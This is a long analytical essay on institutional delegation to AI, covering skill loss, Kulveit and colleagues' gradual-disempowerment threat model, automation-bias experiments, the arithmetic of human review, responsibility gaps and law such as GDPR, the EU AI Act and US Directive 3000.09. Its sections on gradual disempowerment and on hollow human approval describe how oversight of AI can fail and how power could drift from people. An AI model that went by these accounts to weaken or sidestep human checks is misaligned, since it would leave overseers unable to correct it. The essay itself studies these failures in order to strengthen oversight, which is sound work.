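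Institutions can lose skills even before the software is ready. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". People who expect a machine to take over a job stop training for it, and employers stop paying for the training. Suppose a grid operator has 100 control-room engineers, loses 8 per cent of them a year and hires no replacements. After five years it has 66. If it then starts hiring again and training takes three years, it will be down to 51 before the first recruit can run a shift. AI can also take over the easy cases that recruits used to learn from.

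The pressure to delegate grows after an institution starts delegating, because each year its staff go without practice makes it harder to return to human decision-making. New York's utility regulators have cited a "growing dependency" on AI as a risk, according to Utility Dive.

Institutions can sometimes rebuild a lost skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching students to navigate by the stars but resumed years later, in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. But the Academy still had textbooks and officers who remembered the method. Institutions have to pay every year to maintain a skill they hope never to use, which makes the training easy to cut.

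### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could eventually lose its influence over its own institutions through such pressures, without any AI system seizing power. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because governments and companies need people to do the work. A government depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can protest, refuse an order or soften a harsh rule.

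If AI did most of the work governments need people for, governments could more easily ignore the public. The paper compares this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can become less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxes. People's loss of influence in one area would then spread to others. Companies that profited from AI could spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make further automation easier. Companies that held back from automating would lose to their competitors.

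Elections might continue and officials might still sign the decisions, but an entire society would then have formal authority without real authority. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that better-behaved AI alone would prevent this, because competition between institutions creates the incentives to delegate. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their case relies mostly on history and economic reasoning, since no country has yet automated enough of its government to test it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their account includes only feedback that makes the trend worse. He argues that people organise against technologies that threaten them, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The benefits scandals partly support him. Legal challenges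 helped to end Robodebt, Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings, and the Dutch cabinet resigned. But each correction took years and depended on judges, journalists and lawyers who did not rely on the system.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a slow danger gives people time to understand it and respond, possibly with help from AI. It also argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates control over AI systems from control over the things people care about. A household, for example, wants the heating to work in January but doesn't want to choose which breaker opens. The distinction is a good reply to the claim that all delegation is a loss, but it doesn't help much if the heating stops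 working and nobody can change how the system makes its choices.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts dependence on AI, or a temporary handover, as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. No delegation in utilities, armed forces or public services comes close to this threshold today. The loss of skills is still a warning sign, because it removes one means of restoring that influence.

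AI could also transfer power to a small group of people. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter found this more convincing than the idea that humanity as a whole will lose control. For example, a president whose army consists largely of machines has fewer soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order.

### What holds institutions back

Liability raises *c* for the institution that delegates. A power company that expects to pay for a blackout has a reason to test its software before relying on it. The Pentagon applies a similar principle to programming. According to Savage Minds, guidance its chief information officer signed on 31 August treats any code written with AI as "unverified input" and holds people fully accountable for the result.

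Fear of blame can lead an individual to defer to the system. If an engineer overrides it and is wrong, she must explain the mistake alone, but if she follows its advice, she can blame the software. To make her more careful, the institution has to ask for her reasons whether she accepts or rejects a recommendation.

The Barrier Removal Board could remove a safeguard that exists only in the Pentagon's own manuals at its next monthly meeting, but removing one set by statute would take an act of Congress.

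Professional caution also slows delegation, as with the Finnish companies that want to see an AI's plan before it acts on their networks. Army Cyber Command has formalized this caution. It gives each agent the same work role as a human specialist and trains it much as it trains people. Staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may continue a task unsupervised. Ceder reports that, according to Eubank in October, all work still had a human in the loop and each team of agents checked in with its human team every day.

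The board decides task by task, so it can let an agent sort log files unsupervised without also letting it attack a network. But the board is part of the command that gains from the speed, and Ceder's report doesn't say what standard an agent must meet. The board could make each permission expire after a fixed period, so that supervision resumes unless the board votes to extend the permission.

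## Whether human approval keeps the decision with people

Army Cyber Command keeps a human in the loop for all its AI agents' work, and many other institutions promise something similar. Approval keeps real authority with people only if the approver would refuse a bad proposal. The approver therefore needs time to examine the case, enough competence to judge it, information that doesn't come from the AI, freedom to refuse, and feedback on past mistakes.

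A benefits officer who must approve a model's finding that a claimant owes $5,000 needs to see the claimant's payslips, because the model's summary will support its finding. She also needs enough time to read them and has to know the benefit rules. If her manager treats every refusal as a delay, she isn't really free to refuse. And unless somebody tells her which of last month's approvals a tribunal overturned, she can't know how good her decisions are. More of one condition doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example, an expert with a whole afternoon to review the Minab target would still have approved it if she had checked it only against the outdated database.

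Official policies only partly address what human reviewers need. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get round most of these restrictions by having someone click "approve". Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Only seven ask for "meaningful" oversight, and none of them defines it. These seven suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other relevant information, but their suggestions do not include time or feedback.

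### The arithmetic of review

If software recommends 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one team reviewing them without a break has 86 seconds for each, enough to read the recommendation and do little else. Ten teams would have about 14 minutes per target, enough to open a recent satellite image and search for the name of a building. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, although planners could have reviewed some of them earlier. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on some names from Lavender, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong.

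Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch 30 per cent of those, stopping 30 bad strikes and missing 70. They will probably reject some sound recommendations too. If they reject 5 per cent of the 900 sound ones, or 45, they approve 925 targets in total, of which 70, or 7.6 per cent, are wrong. Without review, 10 per cent would have been wrong. Anyone who hears that a human approved every target would probably imagine a bigger improvement. The reviewers' superiors might also notice that 45 of the 75 rejections were mistaken and tell them to reject fewer.

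Reviewers might check a more accurate system less carefully, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers who now rarely see a mistake catch 10 per cent of them instead of 30 per cent, 18 errors pass. That is far better than 70, so the army should still prefer the more accurate system. But almost all of the improvement comes from the software, and the human check prevents only two errors.

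### Automation bias and its opposite

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing a problem the system didn't flag). The staff who relied on Maven to catch stale intelligence were vulnerable to errors of omission. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its summary of the research that false alarms are a common cause. For example, an engineer who has driven out to check a transformer after each of the last five alarms, and found nothing wrong, may well ignore the next one.

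Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, show how an institution can lead people to trust a system too much or too little. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with much the same automatic functions. The Army made automatic engagement the Patriot's default and trained crews with repetitive drills. This helps to explain why the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 accepted the Patriot's mistaken classification. The Navy taught Aegis crews that their equipment could fail and assigned several sailors to identify aircraft, which they could do by hand even while the system was running automatically. Yet the Aegis crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded correct data about the Iranian airliner, so teaching people to be sceptical doesn't help much if they doubt the system when it is right.

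The largest experiment on the subject in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then got a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

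Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by arguing that beginners know enough to trust the technology but not enough to recognise its limits. Self-confidence mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, against 18 per cent for people with a perfect practice score. These differences are modest, switching is not always a mistake because the suggestion might be right, and no lives depended on the answers.

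Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who had also attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets switched a little more than half as often as the civilians. Describing the source as well tested nearly doubled how often the cadets switched, but barely affected the civilians. The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that their training may be the reason.

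That may be so, but the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so part of the cadets' independence may have come from their skill at the task. That would be useful to know, because an army can more easily teach officers to recognise aircraft than to be wary of machines in general.

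Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks quickly, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Studies of experts doing familiar tasks in their own field found much weaker bias or none. However, a caseworker with 60 files to clear by Friday is also under pressure to work quickly.

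### Doctors and language models

Wrong advice can make even experienced experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. According to the review, when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. One might have expected so many errors to make the radiologists suspicious.

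In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support made decisions less accurate than they were with no support. People also deferred more when the advice was harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar result from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's data labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort and when they already had a favourable view of AI.

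Language models make over-reliance harder to measure, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), because they hold conversations, produce long texts and serve many purposes. When an AI gives a radiologist a single rating, researchers can record whether she accepts it. But a caseworker who reads a two-page AI summary might rewrite the conclusion and keep a false sentence from the first page, and it isn't obvious how to score her reliance on it.

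Results so far are mixed. In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors used a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. So these doctors mostly failed to benefit from good advice, rather than rubber-stamping it. A later study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

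*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which a chatbot prepared assessments before patients saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have caught its errors, because the researchers didn't deliberately introduce any.

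Ease of checking probably explains some of these differences. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. A benefits officer can verify a claim about a payslip in a minute if the system links to the payslip. She has no similar way to verify that a claimant has a 70 per cent risk of fraud, and a fluent explanation may just make her more confident in the number.

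Green's review is the most pessimistic of these sources about whether people can tell good advice from bad. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendation, but typically to detain someone the algorithm would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Both groups were free to reject the algorithm's advice. Green reports as an exception that staff who screened child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

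### Taking over from the machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, along with the job of watching the machine. When people take over, they face the hardest cases without the practice they used to get from routine ones. Suppose an engineer made 40 switching decisions every winter and a system now makes 38 of them. She gets the two it couldn't handle, and she has almost forgotten how the network responds when she opens a breaker.

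Green connects this to a mismatch in the idea of oversight. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

A well-known example is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had rarely handled such a situation, put the plane into a stall and didn't recognise it despite the warnings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita blame the confusing alerts as well as the crew's dependence on automation. They also note that automation has made flying much safer overall, so the remedy can't simply be to remove it. Instead, airlines have pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators. A welfare agency could similarly have its officers decide a few cases a week unaided, though those cases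 would take longer.

### Judgement in design and judgement under fire

If people under pressure are poor at checking a system, an institution might do better to focus on the system's design. Michael Santoro, whose doubts about officials reviewing outputs appeared earlier, makes this argument about war in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one that might carry explosives or a family. They have only weak cues, such as how it moves and where it has been. Santoro argues that engineers can build those cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. Otherwise, he sees no reason to trust a tired soldier's intuition either.

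Any rule for the van has to trade missed threats against dead civilians. Let *p* be the probability that the van is a threat, *M* the harm from ignoring a real threat and *C* the harm from attacking an innocent van. Attacking causes less expected harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

A command that considers killing an innocent family nine times as bad as missing a threat should attack only when *p* is above 0.9. The formula is not from Santoro's essay, but it illustrates what he means by a design choice. He thinks commanders should decide in advance how to weigh the two errors, in line with doctrine and law, instead of leaving each operator to do it in a few seconds. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, but they would no longer be the main safeguard on each shot.

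Santoro is right that operators shouldn't each have their own *C* and *M*. But a threshold of 0.9 works only if the model is correct in 90 per cent of the cases where it reports 90 per cent confidence, and a model trained in one town may be badly wrong in the next. Detecting system-wide failure is also slow. Suppose the share of mistaken strikes doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. After 40 strikes, a monitor could expect four errors instead of two, but a system with the original 5 per cent error rate would produce four or more about one time in seven by chance. This count also assumes that somebody discovers the errors within hours, which rarely happens in a war.

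Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argues from experience that decisions in close combat must stay with a person. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes leading a platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his.

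This could be evidence for Santoro, since a skilled leader with good information got it wrong. Ramos concedes that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting it decide. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks soldiers can infer intent from context in a way that a program matching statistical patterns can't. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is less for them to misidentify.

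Ramos's story supports his claim about responsibility better than his claim about judgement. It doesn't show that people read a chaotic street more accurately than software would, and neither essay gives data comparing the two. The two men's main disagreement is about how much of a fight anybody can foresee. A catapult launch from an aircraft carrier is nearly the same every time, so engineers can test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with next month's street fight. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) explains that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to stay "out of the loop" during a launch while the computer sets the angle. Manual correction at that point makes a crash more likely.

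The two positions also overlap more than they seem to. An operator can refuse a bad recommendation only if the designers gave her a screen that shows the evidence and a process that leaves time to look at it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system, and therefore recommends certification before the military awards a contract. Moving judgement into design also gives authority to whoever sets the balance between *C* and *M*, which will be the vendor if the buyer doesn't set it.

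### Making approval count

An institution could spend more time reviewing the gravest cases. Ten teams have 240 hours of review time a day. If they spend an hour on each of the 100 targets closest to homes, schools or clinics, they have 140 hours left for the other 900, or a little over nine minutes each instead of 14. That seems worthwhile, but it depends on identifying the right 100. If the target list recorded the Minab school as a military building, the school would have been among the other 900. The teams should therefore give the full hour to some randomly chosen targets as well.

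An independent second source addresses that weakness more directly. In the earlier example, 70 errors passed the reviewers. A second team that used fresh satellite images and found 60 per cent of errors would reduce the 70 to 28, but it might find none if it consulted the same database. Using another AI as the second reviewer raises the same concern. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that audit software rely too much on the assurances of an automated checking tool, as people do with AI.

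Reviewers can also decide before they see the system's answer. For example, an analyst would record what a building appears to be used for before seeing Maven's label. Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Because deciding first takes nearly as long as working without the system, it is better suited to asylum claims than to urgent decisions such as how to respond to an incoming missile.

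None of these measures shows how many errors the reviewers catch. A single bad proposal could show whether the substation engineer was paying attention, but an institution needs many planted errors to measure a catch rate. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be from about 15 to 52 per cent. If they catch 60 of 200, the range narrows to about 24 to 37 per cent. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and a separate safeguard has to remove every test case before anyone can act on it, because an army that lost track of a fake target could cause the kind of accident it was trying to prevent.

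Override rates are easier to collect but can mislead. If two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, one might reject 70 bad ones and 5 good ones while the other rejects 8 bad and 67 good, and both would have an override rate of 7.5 per cent. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. That is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but a target override rate would encourage reviewers to reject sound recommendations to look independent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a more useful measure: how often a person who was right at first changes to a wrong answer after seeing the system's advice. An institution can collect this only if reviewers record their own view before seeing the advice and somebody later establishes the correct answer.

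Finding the correct answer is often the hardest part. A benefits agency could fully reinvestigate 200 approved cases a year, including cases where nobody appealed. Armies need to inspect what they hit. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for reports after each operation on where AI choices worked or failed, and for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The reviewers themselves also need to see the results, which secrecy may prevent.

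Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, show that its form of human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. This rule would be hard to apply to secret military software, and it would delay some useful tools. But it would put the burden of proof on the institution that wants to rely on human approval, and most institutions have never measured how many errors their reviewers catch.

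## Who is answerable, and which decisions the law reserves for people

An officer who approves 1,000 targets in a day also approves every mistake among them, including those she could not have caught. It seems unfair to blame her for those, but somebody should answer for them. Many rules on AI deal with this by requiring a person in the process, but they differ in how much control that person must actually have.

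### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. A learning system acts on patterns it found in data, so its designers don't fix its behaviour in advance and its operators can't fully predict it.
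3. Neither group is therefore responsible when the system makes an unforeseen mistake.
4. The system can't be responsible either, because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that nobody may fight a war with weapons that leave no one answerable for wrongful deaths. He concludes that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical. On this reasoning, using them would be unethical even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

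People can be responsible for harm even if they couldn't predict exactly what would happen. A gunner can't predict exactly where each shell will land, but the officer who orders him to shell a crowded market is still responsible for the deaths. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, the army knew before it approved wide use of the system that about one name in ten was wrong. It couldn't know which names, but it could foresee thousands of errors, and it could have set a higher threshold or required longer checks. Commanders and officials are answerable for choosing to delegate and for how well they tested the system first. A supplier is answerable for the faults it knew about and didn't disclose. The Pentagon takes a similar position, at least about its own staff. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that an official told NOTUS that responsibility for using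 AI lawfully rests with the human operator and the chain of command.

This reply is less convincing when no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. But bridges can have such faults too, and legislators can make somebody pay for the harm without proof that anybody was careless. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was negligent. It covers death, injury and damaged property, but not a benefit that an agency wrongly stopped.

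Criminal law leaves a wider gap. Most war crimes under the statute of the International Criminal Court require intent and knowledge, and the rule that makes commanders liable for their subordinates applies to crimes that people commit. A commander who carelessly trusts software that mistakes a school for a barracks may have committed no war crime, although his own military could discipline him. The same would be true if he had carelessly trusted an old map, so the gap existed before AI, although AI makes it more important.

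### Blame for the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed when an automated system fails than that nobody will be. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, which protects the technology and the institution behind it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

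In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching for hours over a system that rarely required her to intervene.

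Requirements for human approval can make this worse. A benefits officer with two minutes per case has formal authority over each decision but very little real authority, and she will still have to explain any mistake a newspaper finds. It would be fairer to ask who could have changed the result. For the Minab strike, that would include the people who approved the target, the officials who kept two unconnected databases, and those who cut the civilian harm teams.

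### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013. They wanted people to understand a weapon, direct it and answer for what it does, and thought pressing a button was not enough. The phrase is attractive partly because it is vague enough for governments with quite different policies to endorse.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made it more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), borrowing from a philosophical theory of what it takes for people to control their own actions. They set two conditions:

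- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the chain of design and operation understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose the AI at the substation has no data on hospitals. The company cares whether a hospital loses power, but that concern can't affect which disconnections the system proposes. The arrangement fails the tracking condition even if an engineer approves each one, unless she knows about the hospital herself and has time to refuse. It fails the tracing condition if the engineer doesn't understand the system, the manager who bought it relied on a brochure, and the vendor doesn't know about the substation.

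Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A protective relay can meet both, because its setting reflects what the engineers wanted and they know they must answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore come close to Santoro's view that judgement belongs in the design. Their account is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The grid company may want low costs while the regulator wants reliability, and the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority. Inspectors also have nothing to measure under this condition, so legislators have mostly written simpler rules.

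### GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known civil rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions necessary for a contract, and for decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Public agencies mostly rely on the third, so how well people are protected often depends on the law that authorises the system.

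European data protection authorities anticipated that an agency might have an employee click "approve" to escape Article 22. Their 2018 guidance says that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture doesn't count. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court took a similar approach to Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, finding that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic.

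In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA argued in effect that it had decided nothing, since the bank chose whether to lend. If the court had accepted this, neither company would have owed her the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR, because the bank could say a person had made the decision and SCHUFA could say it had not made one.

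This ruling is the clearest legal recognition that a system can in practice make a decision even when it formally only advises. The court relied on the finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, but it set no percentage. In the UK, council staff cleared most of the housing benefit claims that a government model had flagged, so that model's score probably wouldn't meet the test. A score that staff followed 98 times in 100 probably would. Claimants must still discover the score and challenge it themselves. The ruling also doesn't help much when a language model influences a decision by leaving a fact out of a summary, because there is no single output to compare with the result.

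German administrative law lets an authority issue a fully automated ruling only if a legal provision allows it and the case involves no discretion or room for judgement. A computer can therefore apply a tax rate, but a person has to decide whether hardship justifies waiving a penalty. This matches the distinction between applying a fixed rule and delegating a decision quite closely. The law might not prevent another Robodebt, because officials could classify income averaging as plain arithmetic.

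Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR after it left the EU but loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone, provided they tell people, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Although the Act weakens the restrictions, it improves the definition of a solely automated decision, which is now one with no "meaningful human involvement". This test concerns what the person did rather than whether one was present. But ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could decide that clicking to approve a computer's decision is enough.

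### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems, and these duties apply without a claimant having to act first. The high-risk list includes many systems used for public benefits, asylum and credit scoring, and systems used as safety components in electricity and water supply. Developers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

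These duties come closer to protecting real authority than a bare approval requirement does. They cover competence and the freedom to refuse, but they set no minimum time per case and don't require anyone to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch, so a company could probably comply with a good manual and a training course.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. If each independently catches 30 per cent of false matches, together they catch 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²). They will catch fewer if a blurred photograph leads them both to make the same mistake. The Act allows exceptions to this rule for policing, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

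A further exception covers systems that only perform a preparatory task, provided they don't profile people. A tool that summarises asylum interviews might qualify because the caseworker has formal authority over the assessment, even though a bad summary can determine the outcome.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for uses on the high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

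### US Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders and operators must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

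The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though American officials often claim that it does. In 2021 an army colonel said that a person had to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong". The official who spoke to NOTUS in 2026 made a similar claim. Under the directive, a commander could exercise "appropriate" judgement without approving each strike, by choosing the area, the hour and the type of target, then launching a weapon that picks the individual vehicle. This may be sensible at sea.

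The Pentagon's definitions also depend on how a weapon is meant to be used. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons capable of acting fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine says crews will use them that way. Human control of these weapons depends on crews following the doctrine, including when the enemy jams the radio link.

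The directive's strongest safeguard is that senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In 2022, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Breaking Defense reported that the deputy secretary can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon wouldn't discuss which weapons had gone through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The review is at least an official process that a weapon's developers can't complete alone, though outsiders have no way to tell whether it has ever stopped a weapon.

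President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and called for annual reviews after that. Until the Pentagon publishes a new text, outsiders can judge only the 2023 wording. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that requirement. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but that clause refers to civil liberties such as free speech and privacy and doesn't mention wrongful strikes.

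The military's targeting doctrine had already moved in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says an April revision describes current practice as having a human in the loop and future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, which doesn't contradict the revision because the passage on autonomy is about the future.

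Congress's audit office examined how the Pentagon follows its own guidance on responsible AI, which includes monitoring systems after deployment. It surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidance, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the guidance had also filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

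A statute would be harder to waive. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). If Congress passes the provision, its effect will depend on whether "authority" means the right to refuse a strike or a realistic chance to judge one.

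### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It was still valuable, because neither country gains much from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, and each wants to know that the other won't do so.

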